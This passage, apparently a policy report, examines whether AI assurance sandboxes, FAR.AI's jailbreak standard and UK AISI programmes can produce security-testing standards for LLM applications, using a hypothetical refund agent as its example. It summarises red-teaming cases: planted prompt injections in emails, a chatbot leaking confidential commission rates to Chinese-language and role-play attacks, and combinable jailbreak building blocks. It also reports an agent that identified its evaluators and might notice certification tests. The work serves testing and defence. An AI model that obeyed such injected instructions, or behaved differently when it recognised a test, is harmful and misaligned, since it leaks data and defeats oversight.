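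In February 2025 the two organisations began a pilot that tested working applications instead. By May they had paired 17 deployers, including a hospital, an airport and several banks, with 16 specialist testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* (2025) records that they published the findings on 29 May. In July they turned the pilot into the permanent Sandbox. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *New initiatives announced to help businesses protect data and deploy AI* (2025) notes that the expanded scheme covers agents, data leakage and prompt injection. The Sandbox had tested 30 applications by May 2026, according to The Edge Singapore.

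### How the online shop could take part

The shop with the refund agent is the kind of company the organisers want in the Sandbox. An application has to use a language model (with a few exceptions), be live or close to it, and give the organisers a chance to learn something new. The foundation introduces the shop to possible testers, and the shop chooses one after commercial discussions. The shop and the tester then have up to three months to run the tests and write a case study.

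The tests run on the shop's systems or the tester's. Despite its name, the Sandbox provides no isolated test environment. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), IMDA and the foundation charge nothing for guidance or introductions, but the tester may charge the shop. In 2025 the organisers were working on paying part of that fee, on conditions that included testing in Singapore.

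The shop would publish what its agent does, which risks it considered, how the tester measured them, what went wrong during testing and how much work it took. The results stay with the shop and the tester, and IMDA sees them only if a participant asks it to. Other regulators may observe unless the shop refuses, and nobody certifies the agent at the end.

### What the pilot found

Deciding what to test was harder than participants expected. Some rated each risk on a long list, which makes the choice easier to defend to a regulator. Others asked what would hurt the business or its customers most, which was quicker.

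Most participants worried about wrong answers. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) shows that 15 of the 17 applications were tested for inaccuracy, but only three for security and three for inappropriate disclosure of data. This is partly because 12 of the applications were for the deployers' own staff. The pilot therefore provides far less evidence about security than its size suggests.

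Finding suitable test data was a problem in 13 of the 17 cases. Historical records were scarce or needed new labels, and public benchmarks didn't cover companies' internal documents. Testers often had to invent realistic questions, unusual cases and attacks. Most ran only a few hundred test cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

Those numbers are small for catching rare failures. To be 99.99 percent confident of catching a failure that happens 0.01 percent of the time, a tester needs about 92,000 prompts, not the roughly 10,000 that Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI gives in an essay within the report. With 10,000 prompts, the tester has only a 63 percent chance of seeing the failure even once.

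The pilot also favoured testing the steps inside an application, not only its answers. Changi General Hospital was testing software that summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up. Its tester, SoftServe, compared the final output with an expert's version, then added two checks. One compared the facts the model had extracted with the correct facts. The other ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines to see whether they led to the right recommendation. Ordinary code could run both checks, and they made it easier to trace a wrong answer to its cause. Knowing an application's internal steps also helps attackers. Advai, a British testing firm, improved its attacks on CheckMate, a scam-checking service on WhatsApp, once it knew how each step passed work to the next.

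In at least 13 cases, testers used a language model to judge the answers because people could not read enough of them. The foundation recommends checking these judges against human experts and continuing to monitor them for silent failures. That seems wise, because the automated judge behind FAR.AI's leaderboard missed nearly a quarter of real jailbreaks.

### A chatbot that leaked more in Chinese

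One of the few security cases involved a high-tech manufacturer that chose to remain anonymous. Its employees used a chatbot to look up product specifications and solve technical problems. The chatbot searched internal documents before answering. It ran on Mistral-7B, an open-weight model that the company had trained further to handle Chinese. The company worried that the chatbot might reveal trade secrets or its own system prompt.

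Vulcan, a firm that sells AI security testing and protection, attacked the chatbot from outside through a connection the manufacturer provided. The project took two weeks, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025). Vulcan's software used the system prompt to generate tailored attacks, about 40 in English and about 40 in Chinese for each threat. Together with the accuracy tests, this came to more than 1,600 cases, split about evenly between the two languages. A language model graded the responses to the attacks, while Vulcan's staff and the manufacturer's product specialists checked the technical vocabulary.

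Attacks in Chinese succeeded nearly twice as often as attacks in English. For example, the chatbot refused when Vulcan asked for confidential sales commission rates in English, but listed them when asked in Chinese and added a reminder not to tell clients. Role-play was the most effective of the 28 attack strategies.

The testing also shut down the chatbot's connection for a time, because Vulcan's requests exceeded the chatbot's traffic limit. Vulcan now suggests that testers slow their traffic or warn the deployer first.

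To prevent the leaks, the case study recommends masking the most confidential material before the chatbot can search it, and checking whether each employee has permission to see a document. It also recommends better safety training for the model in Chinese. The manufacturer could do this training because it controlled its own version of the model, but the online shop rents its model and could only ask the developer to do it.

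The case study doesn't give the attack success rate in either language. "Nearly double" could mean 2 percent against 1, or 60 against 30, and a buyer would react very differently to each. The marking rule is a little loose. The judge marked the chatbot as failing whenever it went along with the attacker's goal, so making up a commission rate might have counted as leaking one. Even if all 40 attacks for a threat had failed in one language, the true success rate for similar attacks could still have been about 7 percent.

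### The Starter Kit and where its parts came from

The main product of this work is IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, a set of voluntary guidelines published in January 2026. It covers inaccuracy, bias, undesirable content, data leakage and attacks through prompts. More than 60 companies commented on the draft.

To test the refund agent for prompt injection, the shop would list every outside source the agent reads, plant harmful instructions in a few realistic emails, and give the agent ordinary tasks that require reading them. The shop would count how often the agent obeyed the planted instructions and check that it still handled honest complaints. To test for data leakage, the shop could put fake customer records in its database and see whether anyone could extract them. The guidelines separate the rate at which an application reveals real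 secrets from the rate at which it only tries to. That distinction would have resolved the doubt about the manufacturer's chatbot.

The shop would have to set its own pass mark, preferably before testing. The guidelines describe Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies whose default pass mark is 95 percent safe responses, though users can change it. That would be much too low for the refund agent. If the agent resisted 95 percent of malicious emails, a thief who sent fifty would have about a 92 percent chance of getting at least one refund. The guidelines warn that some failures are too serious to tolerate even once, but the shop has to decide which ones.

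IMDA credits the pilot, workshops, recent research and two government agencies as well as the public comments. The security chapters contain enough detail to trace several parts:

| Part of the Starter Kit | Where it came from | From a sandbox trial? |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a data leakage test in two languages | Vulcan's work for the manufacturer | Yes |
| Example of turning 68 sensitive questions into 680 attacks | The testing firm AIDX's work on Fourtitude's customer service chatbots | Yes |
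| Example of combining public and custom attacks | Advai's test of CheckMate, with 386 prompts written by people | Yes, but Lakera and Microsoft made the main public attack sets |
| Recommended security benchmarks | MLCommons, Lakera, Meta and Microsoft | No |
| Recommended lists of attack techniques | OWASP, MITRE and others | No |
| Example of a 95 percent pass mark | Litmus | No |

The pilot therefore supplied good worked examples, but most of the attacks and measures came from elsewhere. The timing supports this, because a draft covering four of the five risks was ready for public comment when the pilot's findings appeared. IMDA must have settled much of the structure while the trials were still running.

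Companies can run some of the tests with Moonshot, free software from the AI Verify Foundation. In the data leakage test described in the foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, a language model marks the app's replies to a set of prompts, and the software gives a grade from A to E. The user chooses how many prompts to send, so two companies could both advertise an A after very different amounts of testing.

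In October 2026 IMDA added a separate kit for agents. It helps companies check which tools an agent used, what data it accessed and what it decided (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). By then the Sandbox had tested at least one agent, a property company's assistant described in AI Verify Foundation's *CityInsights*, so its trials may have contributed to the kit.

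### The proposed ISO standard

Singapore has also proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for testing generative AI with benchmarks and red teaming. IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) says the proposal builds on the Starter Kit and the Sandbox, among other work.

The dates make the Sandbox's part in this look smaller. ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a listing by Serbia's standards body, shows that voting on the proposal had closed by 10 June 2025 (ISO stage 10.60). The pilot's findings had been published only 12 days earlier and the permanent Sandbox had not opened, so the proposal was almost certainly written before either could influence it. The text in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence* cites joint tests by government AI safety institutes, Japanese guidance and software such as Moonshot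 and Inspect, but does not mention the pilot.

The trials could still influence the details. Work on the approved project began in September 2025, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, and ISO records show that a working group had prepared a draft by mid-2026. Other organisations are also contributing, including MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks.

Even a finished standard might leave many security questions open. The proposal sets out what a good assessment should cover but deliberately gives no figures, such as a minimum number of prompts. It excludes data poisoning and deals with systems that take in text and produce text, so it may not fully cover an agent that also transfers money.

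Outside ISO, there is little public evidence that foreign governments or large buyers ask for results based on the Starter Kit. IMDA is developing benchmarks for Southeast Asia, which could make the kit more useful to Singapore's neighbours.

### A market for testers

The Sandbox has had a clearer effect on the testing business. It gives testing firms real applications to practise on, introductions to customers and a published case study to show future customers. However, buyers had no agreed way to recognise a competent tester, and EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports that technical testers were in short supply.

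In May 2026 the foundation announced a programme to accredit testing firms, and AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists it among the measures IMDA introduced in October. The foundation will assess firms on their technical skill, finances and readiness to test, using IMDA's guidelines for testing applications as the benchmark. Accreditation plays the same role for laboratories that test products such as kettles, but those laboratories also have a standard with a pass mark, which AI testing firms lack.

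Six of the seven firms that The Edge Singapore names as interested were testers in the pilot. Their experience is a good reason to accredit them. But some of their case studies appear in the guidelines they will be judged against, so the foundation should take care that newcomers with different methods can also qualify.

### Volunteers and confidential results

A company that expects an embarrassing result can stay out of the Sandbox. One that joins and does badly can still launch its product, and the public will not learn the result. These terms are a weakness if the Sandbox is meant to protect customers, but they are easier to defend if it is meant as a way to learn about testing, because banks and hospitals would probably be much less willing to take part if a regulator saw every failure. Even under these terms, several pilot participants remained anonymous.

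The Sandbox also tests applications, not the frontier models underneath them. This mostly helps the shop, since the tester would examine its payment checks and permissions too. But government evaluators most want to know whether a new model could break into networks, and they would learn little about that from the trials.

The missing success rates are a bigger problem for anyone writing a standard. Pilot participants asked for methods that would give the same result when two testers examined the same system. The pilot could have measured how much testers' results differed, but almost every application had only one tester. Changi Airport's chatbot had two, but they ran different tests. PRISM Eval tried to make it produce unsafe content, while Guardrails AI simulated ordinary travellers with unusual questions. Having a second firm repeat the first firm's test, and publishing only the difference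 between their results, would show whether the method gave consistent results while keeping the airport's score private.

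## Whether sandboxes can set security testing standards

If a second firm repeated the first firm's test on Changi Airport's chatbot and got the same result, Singapore would have the beginnings of a test method. A standard can contain more than a method, though. For the refund agent, a sandbox might try to set any of these:

- a test method, covering how many malicious emails to send, what the attacker knows and what counts as a success
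- a pass mark, such as no more than one undeserved refund in 1,000 attempts
- rules for running the test safely, such as a ban on live payment keys

The argument that sandboxes can set security testing standards has five premises:

1. Sandboxes produce comparable results.
2. Those results reach the people who write standards.
3. The participants resemble the systems that the standard will govern.
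4. A body with authority adopts the method.
5. The method stays valid once developers know it and attackers change.

A test method needs all five. To set a pass mark, someone must also decide how much failure is acceptable. Safety rules need less, because people can tell that a network was left open without comparing scores.

### Comparable results

Comparison is easiest in an isolated test environment, where two laboratories can run the same software on the same mock shop. In June 2026 UK AISI released a playbook on its own testing software, and other organisations can copy its five layers as a reference design or adopt single components. UK AISI also lists a July 2025 exercise in which national institutes jointly tested agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, which are similar to the refund agent's problems.

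Laboratories that share testing software still have to choose important settings. UK AISI showed in 2026 that raising the cap on how much computing an agent could use changed its measured ability and how fast the leading models seemed to be improving. Two laboratories could therefore run the same software with different caps and disagree about the same model.

Regulators' sandboxes have a harder time setting standards because they tend to admit products for being new. CMS Law-Now's *FCA regulatory sandbox* describes some of the first year's tests in the sandbox run by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). One firm tested whether it could sell customers' homes within 90 days and others tested automated financial advice, so a common score for the two would not make sense.

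An organiser could avoid most of this by specifying the attacker's resources and the counting rule before any trial starts. The Configurator's shared format could hold those settings. But Singapore leaves them to each company and its tester, and the AI Act leaves them to each authority and firm. So the first premise holds for isolated environments when someone specifies these settings in advance, but so far it mostly fails for the other two kinds of sandbox.

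### From the trial to the people who write the rules

In Singapore, the results can easily inform guidance and standards because IMDA helps run the Sandbox, publishes the Starter Kit and promotes the proposed ISO standard. European law requires reports on the AI Act's sandboxes to include lessons and, where relevant, recommendations for revising the Act and the detailed rules under it. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) notes that "evidence-based regulatory learning" is a stated objective of these sandboxes, but that much of the system is not yet operating.

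Older sandboxes are the best guide to what happens in practice, and the financial one is a little discouraging. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), the founding proposal, listed faster launches, easier access to finance, more products tested and better consumer safeguards as expected benefits, but not better rules. Researchers have mostly looked for the same sort of benefit. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* found that firms raised 15 percent more capital after entering, compared with firms that did not enter, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50 percent. This is good evidence about investors, but it doesn't show whether the trials improved regulation.

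One firm in the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* credited its conversations with the regulator for more rigorous policies, but those policies were the firm's own. More recently, the FCA's *Innovation insights* has said that one purpose of sharing what the regulator learns is to strengthen "evidence-led policy and supervision".

The AI Airlock is a closer precedent. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set it up to work with developers of AI medical devices and find out where existing regulation might need to change, according to its *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026. It covered seven technologies, including software that writes clinical notes (MHRA, *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare*, 2026).

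MHRA's *AI Airlock* reports that the Airlock's results informed a national commission that advises the agency on regulating AI in healthcare. A workshop on AI diagnostics also included approved bodies, which assess medical devices for the British market, and the National Physical Laboratory, which specialises in measurement. Their expertise would be useful in writing a test standard.

It is much less clear that the trials changed any rule. The second-phase report recommends changes to the regulatory framework, but the agency states that the report is not formal guidance. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* has a similar notice that it is "not an MHRA policy position". The Airlock therefore supports the second premise as worded, but only weakly supports the stronger claim that sandboxes produce standards.

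The confidentiality that Singapore and the EU offer participants is probably a smaller obstacle to setting standards than it looks. A standards committee needs to know which attacks the test missed and which results two testers could not reproduce, but not which participant failed.

### Whether the volunteers are typical

Singapore's participants were ordinary companies with working products, so a shop with a refund agent would fit in well. But they were volunteers, and organisers who select for novelty bias the sample further. Few of the 17 applications in Singapore's pilot had a security test, so a standard for customer-facing agents based on the pilot would rest on very little evidence. The trials are also brief. MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) describes the Airlock's tests as "only a snapshot" of each product's validation.

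A standard that poorly matches the systems it covers can cause trouble for years. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, most AI risk management standards were developed for narrow systems, before general-purpose frontier models existed. These models create new kinds of risk and worsen existing ones.

How much it matters that a sandbox's participants are volunteers depends on whether the sandbox is setting a test method or a pass mark. Checking a test method requires systems known to differ in security, not a representative sample. A laboratory could deliberately build a badly defended refund agent, put it in the mock shop beside a well-defended one, and see whether the test distinguishes them. But a pass mark based on what 17 volunteers achieved would reflect those volunteers, who may be more careful than most.

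### A body with the authority to adopt the method

Public authorities run or supervise the sandboxes in Singapore and the EU, so they could in principle require a method they had tried themselves. None has done so for prompt injection. The EU has left its cybersecurity standard for high-risk AI to a standards committee.

Elsewhere, testing bodies tend not to combine authority with openness. The NSA can label a model using its classified benchmark, but no outside laboratory can adopt that test. UK AISI publishes many of its methods but cannot make anyone use them, and even its access to models is insecure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, recount that in September the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. In November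 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed gaps in British policy, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and of independent verification of safety claims.

But a method can spread without a law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the industry's standard tool if enough testers use it. They also suggest that UK AISI help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them. Government buyers would then have a list of certified suppliers. Giving the institute this role would take a political decision to widen its mandate.

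The refund agent is an easier case than a frontier model. The shop can consent to a test of its own agent, and an insurer or a large customer could ask for the result as soon as there is a test method worth using.

### Keeping the method valid

Publishing a testing method helps developers prepare for the test, and new attacks can make the method obsolete even if developers don't prepare. A standard written in January 2026, for example, would not have included the automated technique that UK AISI introduced the next month, which generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

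Agents may also learn to recognise the test environment. In April, UK AISI described putting the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. Such an agent might also notice that it is taking a certification test.

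The best reply is to standardise the procedure and keep replacing the attacks. The proposed audit standards board rests on a similar idea. A permanent sandbox would help, because each new group of participants would bring different products and each tester would bring newer attacks. A committee that meets a few times a year can't easily collect that evidence. This seems a better argument for sandboxes than the hope that one round of trials will settle the standard. Laboratories could also keep a few old attacks in every test so that buyers could compare old certificates with new ones.

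### Which sandbox suits which part of a standard

| Part of the standard | Most suitable sandbox | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test method | An isolated environment to develop it, then an assurance sandbox to try it on real products | Several laboratories running the same test on the same system |
| Pass mark | A regulatory sandbox, as a source of evidence | A decision about how much harm is acceptable |
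| Safety rules | An isolated environment | Measurable limits, and an outside check |

So far, sandboxes have contributed most to safety rules. Within three months of the July incidents, NIST, NSA and CISA had published their ten practices, and UK AISI had changed how it runs tests and explained the changes so that others could use them. The institute calls this the first phase of its work. The July failures showed which protections fail, although nobody had designed them as trials. The rules followed quickly because the organisations running tests had an obvious reason to want them.

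Sandboxes are poorly suited to setting pass marks. A trial can show that 1 in 1,000 malicious emails succeeds, but someone still has to decide whether that is good enough. The shop can work this out in money. If it receives 2,000 malicious emails a month and each success costs $40, it loses about $80 a month at that rate, probably less than it loses to damaged stock. No comparable calculation exists for a jailbreak that helps someone make a chemical weapon. The Commons committee put defining harms and acceptable risks first in its list of gaps, and that is a job for politicians and regulators more than for testers.

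### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published a standard without using a regulatory or assurance sandbox. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, released with the leaderboard in July 2026, is based on what other developers already manage, which avoids having to decide how much harm is acceptable. Timm and colleagues reason that fully defining adequate security is complex, but that a model should at least have widely used defences against attacks that are easy to find.

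The standard covers help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It lists 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 add something to make it more persuasive, 17 change the form of the text or turn it into other media, and six are fixed follow-up messages. They can be combined into more than 100 million possible attacks. To meet the standard, a developer's safeguards must prevent any known or easily discovered combination from reliably getting usable help from the model, with "reliably" defined by the leaderboard's 75 percent threshold.

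Developers can meet this bar with defences that some of their competitors already use, such as filters on the model's inputs and outputs and monitors of its reasoning or internal activity. A company that fails can't easily argue that the bar is impossible to meet, since two of the four flagship models showed no universal jailbreaks. Repeating the test on successive models also shows how their security changes in each domain. Expert-built attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in every other domain Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

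Still, a pass mark based on competitors' defences doesn't show that even the best defences are good enough. The 75 percent rule also lets through an attack that works on 70 percent of requests, which would be enough for many criminals. The random search tried only 1,000 combinations. Even if none of them works, by the rule of three up to 0.3 percent of similar combinations could, or about 300,000 in every 100 million. Timm and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits.

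The Minimal Standard does fairly well on the first premise, because FAR.AI specifies the attacks, sample sizes and scoring. Governments, safety institutes, developers and established researchers can request the unredacted version, so another laboratory could probably repeat much of the work. The standard does less well on the last premise. FAR.AI promises periodic revisions, but version 1.0 leaves out attacks that adapt to the target, including the technique UK AISI had introduced five months earlier.

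FAR.AI has no authority to impose this standard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require it in public purchasing, or use it to decide which models most need further testing. The second use is safer for now, because buyers might mistake a pass for proof of security. The standard wouldn't help the shop much, because the tests send messages to a model in an ordinary chat, without an agent, tools or emails from strangers.

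### UK AISI's best-practice programme and other routes

UK AISI is first trying to build agreement among developers. It plans to work with them and others on technical practices that could later inform formal standards. It announced the programme on 12 October 2026, after the prime minister committed in September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI argues that progress in AI has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while a company is still developing a model.

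This order of work is useful because companies can try a practice and find its faults before a committee settles the wording. The institute also has three years of testing experience, and its work with CAISSI might keep British and American methods compatible. But developers can decline to take part, or agree only to practices they already follow. The programme is also about how frontier companies develop models, so it seems more likely to produce rules for containment and monitoring than a test for the refund agent.

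Other groups are working on testing methods directly. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the Safeguards Team at UK AISI, proposes five principles and sets out a step-by-step plan for testing protections against misuse. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge safeguards or compare them across models, and makes seven recommendations. UK AISI reports that an international network of ten members, including the UK, the US, Singapore and the EU, completed its first guidance on best practice in evaluation in July 2026.

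| Route | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's sandbox | Real products | Testers choose different methods |
| EU regulatory sandboxes | A legal duty to report lessons | Few are running, and none has to test security |
| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard | A specified method and a pass mark | No agents or adaptive attacks, and no authority |
| UK AISI's programme | Testing experience and contact with developers | Voluntary, and aimed at frontier companies |
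| International network of institutes | Agreement across countries | Guidance rather than requirements |
| ISO committee | Wide recognition | Slow, with no figures in the current proposal |

These routes could be combined. The institutes could write the method, an assurance sandbox could try it on products, and ISO could publish the parts that worked. Auditors of the kind Brundage and colleagues want could then check whether a developer had used the method honestly.

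### One test, from trial to adoption

Suppose the online shop wants its test for prompt injection to become a standard. The attacker is a program that tries to make the refund agent pay someone other than the original customer, or pay more than the purchase price. It sees only the agent's replies and adapts its emails to them. It can send 200 emails in each of 100 scenarios, such as a damaged lamp or a lost parcel, and a scenario counts as broken if any of the 200 works.

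The first trial could happen today. The shop joins Singapore's Sandbox, hires a tester and builds the mock shop with a fake payment tool. The tester's attacks succeed in six of 100 scenarios. Ordinary code should have blocked all six payments, so the shop learns that its checks have a gap and repairs it. The shop keeps a copy of the unrepaired agent for later comparison.

The method then needs repeated trials on other agents. Ten more shops with different models and payment tools would be a reasonable start, plus one agent that the testers have deliberately left poorly defended. Nothing technical prevents this, but progress would slow at this stage because Singapore doesn't require its testers to share a method, and each shop might have to pay for a test designed around someone else's agent. A public body would probably have to cover the cost.

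The organisers can publish the parts of the method that wouldn't help a thief much, which are the goal, the attacker's access, the 200 emails and the counting rule. The attacking program is harder to release. They could share it only with approved laboratories, as FAR.AI does with its unredacted report, and replace it when a better one appears.

The path would stall at the comparison between laboratories. Two laboratories would have to test the same saved copy of the agent, running on the same version of the rented model, and the developer may retire that version before they finish. They would also need far more scenarios. Suppose the first laboratory breaks the agent in six of 100 scenarios and the second breaks it in 11 of its own 100 similar scenarios. Even if the two tests were equally hard, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. With 1,000 scenarios each,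 a gap between 60 and 110 would almost never arise by chance, so it would show that the laboratories were doing something differently. Each laboratory would then need up to 200,000 emails, which would cost $20,000 at ten cents each. That is affordable, and the institutes' joint exercise shows that organisations can test agents together, but no sandbox has arranged such a comparison for a product like this one.

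If the laboratories agreed, the last step would be adoption, where progress would probably stall again. The ISO committee would have to extend its current proposal to agents that move money. It could adopt the method and let buyers set the pass mark. An insurer might then accept the refund agent if it failed at most one scenario in 100, limit the cover to refunds below $100, and ask for a new test whenever the shop changed its model or the laboratories changed their attacker.
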